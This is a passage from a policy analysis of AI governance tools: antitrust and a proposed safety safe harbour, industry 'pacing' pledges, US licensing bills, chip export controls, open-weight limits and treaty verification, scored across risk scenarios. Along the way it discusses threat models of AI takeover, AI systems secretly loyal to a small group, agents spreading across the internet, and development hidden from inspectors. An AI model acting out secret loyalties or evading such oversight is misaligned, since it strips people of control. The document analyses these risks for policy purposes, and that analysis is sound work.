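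Merger control can work quickly. Companies planning a large American deal must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before closing, and officials can extend the wait by demanding more information. But merger control does not cover a company that becomes dominant by building better models instead of buying rivals.

To break up such a company, the government first has to prove in court that the company broke the law. That took almost four years in the US case against Google Search. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, the trial opened in September 2023, and in August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not exist when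 the case began, had started to compete with search. Google has since appealed.

A similar case filed in January 2027 would reach a remedy in about November 2031, not counting any appeal. That is almost at the end of a short timeline. Courts can issue temporary orders sooner, but a judge is unlikely to split a company before deciding whether it broke the law.

A break-up that arrived in time might make misalignment more dangerous. When all abilities are public, the leader's safety in the racing model equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If a court split it into two equal rivals, neither would have a lead, so neither would take any precautions. But real break-ups would rarely split a research team in half. Selling off a cloud business or a browser would reduce a company's power over customers without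 creating another frontier developer.

### Access rules

The order to share search data is an access rule, and AI laws could include others. They could require cloud providers to rent chips to their AI rivals on equal terms, chatbot companies to let customers take their records to a competitor, and developers that supply hospitals and ministries to keep serving them during political disputes. These rules work best if legislators write them in advance, so that access doesn't depend on first winning a five-year lawsuit.

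Access to a model's abilities is more dangerous than access to customers' records. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Chinese developers have used deceptive accounts to collect American models' answers and train cheaper copies on them, a practice called distillation. The copies don't reliably keep the original's safeguards, and their makers often release the weights. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, says distillation has helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

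An access rule that stopped developers from blocking suspicious accounts would speed this up. Legislators could exempt security suspensions, but a dominant company might then call any awkward competitor a security risk, so suspended companies would need a quick way to appeal to somebody outside the company that suspended them.

### What competitors may already do together

Felstead lists ways for developers to cooperate on safety, including testing one another's models, reporting near misses, sharing methods and pooling computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

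American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might condemn a joint pause in AI development outright. Even if the court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

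A pact between developers to pause would work better with firm commitments, notice of failed tests, and proof that rivals were complying, but a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an illegal agreement. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk but, as Felstead notes, achieves little. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

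Sharing warnings carries much less legal risk, but companies say fear of lawsuits limits even this. Meserole testified that the forum's members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, though they were unsure what the law allowed.

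It is hard to tell how much of developers' caution about cooperating is due to antitrust law. Most of the evidence comes from companies that would benefit from legal protection, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

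### The waiver dispute

The antitrust question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says Amodei told the public that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said his company need not wait for an exemption or a law to begin the work. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day (Huamani, 2026).

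Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that an agreement to slow down would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object if each company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

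The case is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement. Altman's reply supported common safety rules but did not promise to slow down. However, judges sometimes infer an agreement when competitors accept a public invitation and then act on it, so the case could still succeed.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If 50 million people paid $240 a year and a slowdown cut the value of their subscriptions by 5%, they would lose $600 million, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion. A company lawyer might reasonably advise against a meeting that carried even a small chance of that liability.

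In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about such agreements. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would help. One preferred regulation to cooperation, saying developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. Another feared that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals.

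The experts know the law well, and their answers are good evidence that a broad exemption would be a mistake, but weaker evidence against a narrow one. The second of the Chamber's two options combined "exemption or guidance", so respondents who wanted only guidance had to separate the two themselves.

Guidance would not have stopped the September lawsuit, because federal agencies cannot prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Just Security makes the same point about cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law protecting such sharing 20 months later.

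Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar proposal for AI in Congress in July. Their bill would protect companies that share warnings, help one another or coordinate delays because of specified dangers, including weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Advisers to the bill's sponsors wrote the Just Security article, so its confident claim that companies could hardly abuse the protection deserves some caution. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in this year's defence bill.

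Political support for an antitrust exemption has since become harder to win. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration has used that term for the companies' request.

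### How a safety pact could hide a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". There is good reason to be suspicious. Suppose a leading company sells $2 billion of AI services a month and expects a cheaper rival to take a quarter of that. A joint "safety delay" of six months would protect $3 billion of the leader's sales, even if the rival's model were harmless. One of the Chamber's experts said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

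The Schiff-Banks bill and submissions to the agencies suggest ways to prevent this.

| Possible abuse | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies delay a harmless product | They must notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that safety was their only purpose | A real safety measure may also be profitable |
| Companies exchange business secrets | Share only what the danger requires, and limit who may use it | Test results can reveal how advanced a model is |
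| Established companies shut out newcomers | Let small developers take part on fair terms | A larger group is harder to keep secure |
| A well-meant agreement increases the danger | A court can stop it at the department's request | Officials may lack the expertise to notice |

The requirement that safety be the only purpose may be too strict. Almost any delay helps somebody's business, so an honest company could still fear losing in court. If judges read the rule loosely, it would protect more honest companies but also more cartels. An independent tester could help by confirming the danger before any delay begins.

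According to comments filed by CEI, a free-market think tank, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center would deny protection to plain agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, and to exchanges of sensitive information that the joint work doesn't need. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes treating information as presumptively lawful to share if it is routine, old and combined from several companies. That is sensible for sales figures but not for warnings about attacks, which are useful only if they are recent and specific. A better rule for warnings would depend on their content, allowing details of the attack but not prices or launch plans.

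The racing model gives another reason to limit what companies share. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, telling each team the other's ability raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. But if the exchange also halved enmity, the chance would fall to about 23%. Cooperation is therefore most useful when it builds trust without revealing who is ahead. For example, an intermediary could warn every developer about a new way to defeat safeguards without naming the company that found it.

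### A small group with lasting power

Antitrust officials usually judge a company's power by its market share and its ability to raise prices or exclude rivals. Political power gained through AI could have other sources. Davidson and two colleagues warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Felstead cites, that a small group might seize power if it alone controls the most capable systems, or if those systems are secretly loyal to it. A company with 20% of sales could have the strongest unreleased model and still look harmless by the usual antitrust measures.

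More developers mean more executives who might try to seize power, but each would face stronger opponents. Suppose each company's leaders have a 2% chance of trying. If there is only one company and its attempt would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful seizure is 1%. With five companies, the total risk is about 0.5% if each attempt would succeed 5% of the time, but about 1.5% if each would succeed 15% of the time. Competition reduces the risk in this example only if it cuts an attempt's chance of success below 10%.

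Whether competition between developers protects against an attempt to seize power with AI depends largely on how far the leader is ahead. If rivals are a few weeks behind, they could help a government detect and resist the attempt. If AI research accelerates itself and the leader gains a year, even several weaker companies may offer little protection. On a short timeline, governments therefore cannot rely on competition alone. They would also need outside inspection of internal models and protection for employees who report secret loyalties.

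Antitrust powers can themselves help a small group gain control of AI models. A president could threaten to break up a company unless it put its models at his service, or promise to tolerate a cartel in return for the same. The Schiff-Banks bill reduces this danger somewhat, because companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay but don't need its approval, and the department needs a court order to stop them.

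### Antitrust in the six cases

| | Mergers and break-ups | Access rules | Safety cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, misuse | Little effect in time, and more suppliers for criminals to try | Harmful if they weaken control of dangerous abilities | Good. Warnings can spread within days |
| Short, misalignment | Risky if they shrink the leader's lead | Little effect | Potentially very useful, if companies share warnings and keep commitments |
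| Short, structural risk | Merger control can help, but break-ups come too late | Useful only if the rules already exist | Mixed. It may help the leaders stay ahead |
| Long, misuse | Mixed. Society depends less on any one model, but criminals have more suppliers | Mixed. Customers can leave careless suppliers, but abilities may spread faster | Good among members, but weak against copies made elsewhere |
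| Long, misalignment | Mixed. More teams can try different safety methods, but the race continues | Some help if safety researchers also get access | Good. Companies can learn from years of shared incidents |
| Long, structural risk | Strongest. Courts have time to act | Strong. Customers and new companies can challenge the leaders | Weakest. Cooperation may harden into a cartel |

The competition policy in the invented example scored 0, 0 and 3. Those scores are fair for merger control and carefully limited access rules, but perhaps too generous for a break-up. If splitting the leader scored −2 in the short misalignment world, it would fail the "never harmful" test. A safe harbour, by contrast, is most useful on a short timeline and most open to abuse on a long one. Congress could limit that abuse by making the protection expire after three years unless members vote to renew it, and by requiring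 a review before the vote of whether prices had risen or new companies had stopped entering the market.

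## Slowdowns, licences, chip controls and limits on open models

An antitrust exemption would let developers agree to slow down, but a slowdown could do great harm. Licences, chip export controls and limits on open-weight models could too. All four stop somebody from building, selling or releasing something, so they can prevent disasters that reporting and testing can only reveal. But they do more damage than reporting and testing if they restrain the wrong people or start at the wrong time.

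### What AI company leaders promised in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced Amodei that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

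He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded within nine hours.

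| Leader | Response on 12 September | Firm commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | No stock market listing in 2026, to leave time for safety work |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |

Altman had also hinted at a coordinated plan in an interview with Fortune (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). But Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

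They had strong reasons not to. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

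The White House accord of 29 September adopted the idea of outside scrutiny but not the slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu notes that it mentions future laws only vaguely. Two weeks before the accord, a coalition had told the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

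In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Three months after the promises, outsiders can see more of what happens inside the companies, but there is no public sign that progress has slowed. METR's November update still found rapid improvement, though many of the models it covered were probably already in training by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for legislation with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, but he still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

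In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a contradiction in Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its lead also makes them race harder. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, the harm from the race outweighs the benefit of the example.

### How much time a slowdown can buy

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act as agents. Researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible. The British institute, for example, could not have replayed its own incident with a model that was unable to carry out an attack.

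His own argument suggests that American companies cannot gain that much time alone. He writes that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. Meserole estimates that the American lead is four to six months.

If Chinese companies keep their present pace, the most time American companies can gain by slowing down, however gently, is the length of their lead. Suppose the lead is five months. If American companies halve their speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts ten months. In that time they make progress that would have taken five months at full speed, so they gain five months. If they cut their speed by only a quarter, the lead lasts 20 months and they make 15 months' worth of progress, which again gains five months.

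The limit is looser if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. If halving American speed also cut Chinese speed by a quarter, the lead would last 20 months, a gain of ten months, which is close to the year Amodei wants. Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

Secret development inside companies could erase the benefit of a slowdown. A company that promises not to release a stronger model can still train one and use it to design the next. The public would see a slowdown while the most dangerous work continued with fewer outsiders watching. A useful agreement therefore has to cover internal training and research, and inspectors need access to both.

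### The jump after a pause

A slowdown can also end badly if factories keep making chips, data centres keep opening and researchers keep finding more efficient methods while it lasts. When it ends, companies can train a much larger model than the last one without having studied any models of intermediate size.

Suppose companies stop for 24 months and then progress at three times the normal speed until they catch up with the old trend.

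| When a dangerous system would have arrived | When it arrives with the pause | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 12 months | After 28 months | 16 months |
| After 24 months | After 32 months | 8 months |
| After 36 months | After 36 months | None |

The pause delays near-term dangers by more than a year but doesn't delay those three years away. It compresses 36 months of progress into the final 12, so people have a third of the usual time to notice each new problem. Two years of safety research could easily outweigh this drawback, but only if the research carries over to the much stronger models that follow.

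Governments can reduce the jump by limiting the supply of chips as well as their use, though this hurts every other industry that needs computing. Alternatively, companies can slow down instead of stopping. If they work at half speed for the same 24 months, they end up 12 months behind the old trend instead of 24. This shortens the catch-up, but a system that would have arrived after 24 months arrives only four months late.

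No AI slowdown has tested any of this. The nearest precedent, a 1974 pause in some recombinant DNA research, is encouraging but small. Leading biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and laboratories largely complied until safety guidelines were ready. Few laboratories did such work at the time, and companies had far less money at stake than AI companies do now.

If the danger never comes, the harm from a slowdown is mostly delayed benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a one-year slowdown postpones treatments that would save 500,000 lives a year. To save as many lives as it loses, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by 1 in 16,000, or the chance of a disaster that kills one million by 50 percentage points. A slowdown is therefore much easier to justify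 against a loss of control that threatens everyone than against ordinary cybercrime.

### Licences and the three American bills

A licensing requirement lets somebody outside the company block a model's release. Without one, the company decides whether its own model is safe enough to release, and it loses money if it decides the model isn't. Amodei would let the government reverse releases as well as block them, though he concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

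All three bills now before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
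| Approval before release | Not as a general rule | Required for advanced models | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Conditions for approval | Yes |
| Limits on how fast abilities grow | No | No | The regulator may impose them |
| Republican support | None formally for the revised bill | None | One sponsor, Maloy |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the July version. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision dropped that provision, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill would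 probably do the least harm of the three on a long timeline, but it has no binding standards, so it relies on officials to recognise a dangerous model and on companies to describe their models honestly.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to the "strict licensing" of the invented example. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement, because a company can challenge a written rule more easily than an improvised order. But the Act requires approval only at release, so a company could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one.

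The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem directly. Its evaluators would test models before internal use too, and the regulator could limit the growth of abilities or the inputs to development, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The limits on inputs could also cover computing power, which would reduce the jump after a slowdown. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

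The same powers would be the most dangerous if misused. An official who can control how fast companies progress can hold back a political opponent and let an ally overtake it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes the emergency power as a targeted power for "serious and immediate danger". Those protections will depend on the final text, especially on how quickly a company can get a hearing.

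The bill's other weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in July 2027, its growth limits could not begin until January 2029, so on a short timeline the emergency orders might be the only part that matters.

All three bills also depend on the agency having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, whose requirement would have real force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could keep pace with every frontier release. If the agency can assess 12 models a year and developers submit 20, 16 models will be waiting after two years. The agency can then either delay harmless products for months or approve models that nobody has properly examined.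 Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, which counts in favour of the SAFE AI Act's approach.

Large companies can tolerate such delays more easily than small ones. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. It may have been sincerely worried, but a company already selling a good product also benefits when its rivals have to wait for a licence. Exempting small developers helps as long as none of them builds a frontier model.

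### A government-run project

Some people would go further and have one government project build the most advanced AI. This would end the race between domestic companies, and the project's director could order a halt without negotiating with competitors or worrying about investors. It would also make compliance with a treaty easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

The project would stop most of the people who can now object from doing so. Employees could not leave for a safer competitor, customers could not refuse the product, and secrecy would prevent scrutiny by courts and journalists. If the project's leaders trained a model to obey them personally, there would be no rival system to detect or resist it. Pooling the chips of five equal companies could also give one training run five times as much computing power, which would cause the kind of sudden jump that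 a pause risks.

The Manhattan Project is a good warning about how such efforts end. The United States started it for fear of a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned over this. Soviet spies also obtained the design despite extreme security. The project suggests that a government can gather talent and build something very difficult in about three years, which is fast enough for a short timeline, but it gives much less reason to think a government would stop when it was wise to.

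If China saw a government project as an attempt to gain a decisive military advantage, it might start its own and cut its safety testing. A government project is therefore most attractive if misalignment is the main danger and other countries have already agreed to limits, and least attractive if the main danger is concentrated power.

### Why chip controls might buy time

Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a few American and allied companies supply most of the chips and the machines that make them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of both to China. If the controls work, they slow Chinese developers and lengthen the American lead. A 12-month lead would let American companies take an extra year during a slowdown without falling behind, which a five-month lead would not allow.

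American policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Amodei wants tighter controls, and Mowshowitz names the three bills he backs in connection with the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the same limits on chipmaking equipment.

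The evidence that chip controls limit computing power is fairly good. Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters in May 2025 put about 75% of capacity in the United States and 15% in China, though the data covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Both estimates are old for this industry, and Kessler had an interest in showing that his policy worked.

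The evidence on model quality is less favourable. Meserole estimates that the American lead has shrunk by about two-thirds, and the controls were in force for much of that time. The lead might have shrunk more without them. But distillation needs far fewer chips than original research, so export controls do little to stop it. They probably do more to limit how many copies of a model China can run at once, which matters more as companies use thousands of agents for research.

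### Why chip controls might speed up a rival

Controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers a large market, since their customers cannot easily buy the better foreign product. Suppose that without controls China would obtain 100 units of computing power in the first year, growing by 30% a year. With controls, it would start at 30 units but grow by 60% a year because China would invest so heavily in its own industry.

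| Years after the controls begin | Yearly supply without controls | Yearly supply with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 220 | 123 |
| 6 | 483 | 503 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 3,299 |

In this example, the controls work for almost six years and then backfire, which would make them a good policy only if timelines are short. But if they raised the growth rate only from 30% to 40%, they would not backfire for about 16 years. The argument therefore depends on how much of China's chip programme is a response to the controls. At least part of the growth would have happened anyway, because China had already set ambitious self-sufficiency targets by 2015, seven years before the controls began.

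Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that makes the most advanced chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If 2030 is right, China will be making its own advanced chips in quantity at about the time a short timeline ends.

Lifting the controls now would not undo this. When the US allowed sales of weaker Nvidia chips to China in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. China would probably buy foreign chips where it needed them and keep building its own industry. The long-timeline argument is therefore strong against starting such controls, but weaker against keeping them once a rival has committed to building its own chip industry.

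As long as every advanced chip depends on a few suppliers, those suppliers' governments can help enforce a treaty by counting what the suppliers sell. The larger loss from chip controls may come later, if they lead to a second supply chain that these governments can't count. Controls that allow time for an agreement in 2028 could therefore make one in 2038 much harder to verify.

Smuggling already makes it difficult to count chips. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed.

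### Limits on open-weight models

The best argument for limits on open models is that nobody can take back published weights. If a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, publishing its weights would be a permanent mistake.

Limits in one country delay access to a capability only until it is available from another. Suppose the best American open model is five months behind the frontier and the best foreign one is seven months behind. An American ban on open models would then delay criminals by two months. It would also force American hospitals, universities and small companies that want to run a model on their own machines to use the foreign one, whose training they cannot inspect.

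Falling training costs weaken a ban further. If the cost falls threefold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $400,000 in five years. A ban on publication does not stop a group from training its own model if it can afford to, and on a long timeline there will be many such groups.

The harm to defenders is easier to see. As the resilience camp warns, outside researchers would lose access they need, and more of the economy would depend on a few suppliers. A bank can run an open model on its own network, but using a closed one may mean sending confidential code to a supplier.

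The evidence does not settle whether governments should restrict open models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for dangerous abilities and prepare to act. The British reports of attackers using cheap open models came later, but ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, so the reports support patching software more than a ban.

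The balance between the benefits and risks of open models probably differs between hacking and biology. An open model can help a defender fix software, but a hospital gains much less protection from having its own copy of a model that can design viruses. Governments could restrict only the open models that do well on demanding tests of their ability to help with biological weapons, and leave most others alone. They could also let defenders use a strong hacking model for several months before anyone publishes its weights.

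### The four restrictions in the six cases

| | Slowdown | Licences | Chip controls | Open-weight limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, misuse | Helps if defenders use the time | Good for leading models if testers are ready | Some help against states, little against criminals | Most useful, especially in biology, but perhaps only for months |
| Short, misalignment | Largest possible benefit, with a risk of a later jump | Strong if they cover internal models | Useful if they lengthen the lead and developers then slow down | Some help, because nobody can shut down every copy |
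| Short, structural risk | Gives legislatures time, but may keep the leaders in front | Dangerous if officials favour their allies | May keep the lead with democracies, but raise tension with China | Harmful if only a few suppliers remain |
| Long, misuse | Little lasting effect | Weaker as training gets cheaper | Weak | Fail once small groups can train their own models |
| Long, misalignment | Probably too early now | Useful if standards keep improving | May put many chips beyond the reach of a treaty | Mixed. They also shut out safety researchers |
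| Long, structural risk | Delays benefits and protects leading companies | Worst. Incumbents and officials gain lasting power | Worst. They may help to build a rival supply chain | Worst. Dependence on a few suppliers grows |

### What verification can fix

Verification makes a promise credible by letting others check it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verification, because they can see whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. To verify an agreement between countries, inspectors would need a register of chips, access to large data centres and some way to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

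The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspection, so countries that complied had no reliable way to find out that a rival was cheating. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Even good inspections need time to find a secret data centre. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding one in any three months, they have a 59% chance over a year, but only a 36% chance if the cheats need just six months. Inspectors also have to look for smaller sites every year as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a project that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 3,300 in two years.

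Amodei welcomes a recent White House agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which gives the two countries a small basis for further cooperation. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it cannot show that either side is telling the truth. Even an agreement that can be verified does not protect against dangers it does not cover.

### What expiry dates and triggers can fix

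An expiry date can end a licensing law that is no longer useful, but it cannot reopen companies that closed while the law was in force or remove chip factories that a rival has already built.

An expiry date can make a slowdown dangerous. If every company may resume full-speed development at once, each will spend the final months preparing to speed up as fast as possible. A better agreement would loosen the restrictions in stages and let inspectors study the models at each stage before allowing the next.

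Triggers are meant to keep restrictions from starting too early. For example, a government could prepare a slowdown but begin it only when AI systems carry out most of a developer's research. As with conditional licensing, this works only if somebody notices in time that this has happened.

A trigger is least useful where an action cannot be undone. If a law restricts open weights only after criminals use a model to make a pathogen, the model will already be on thousands of computers. The trigger for restricting open weights has to be a test result before publication, and testers may have to act on it while still unsure what it means.
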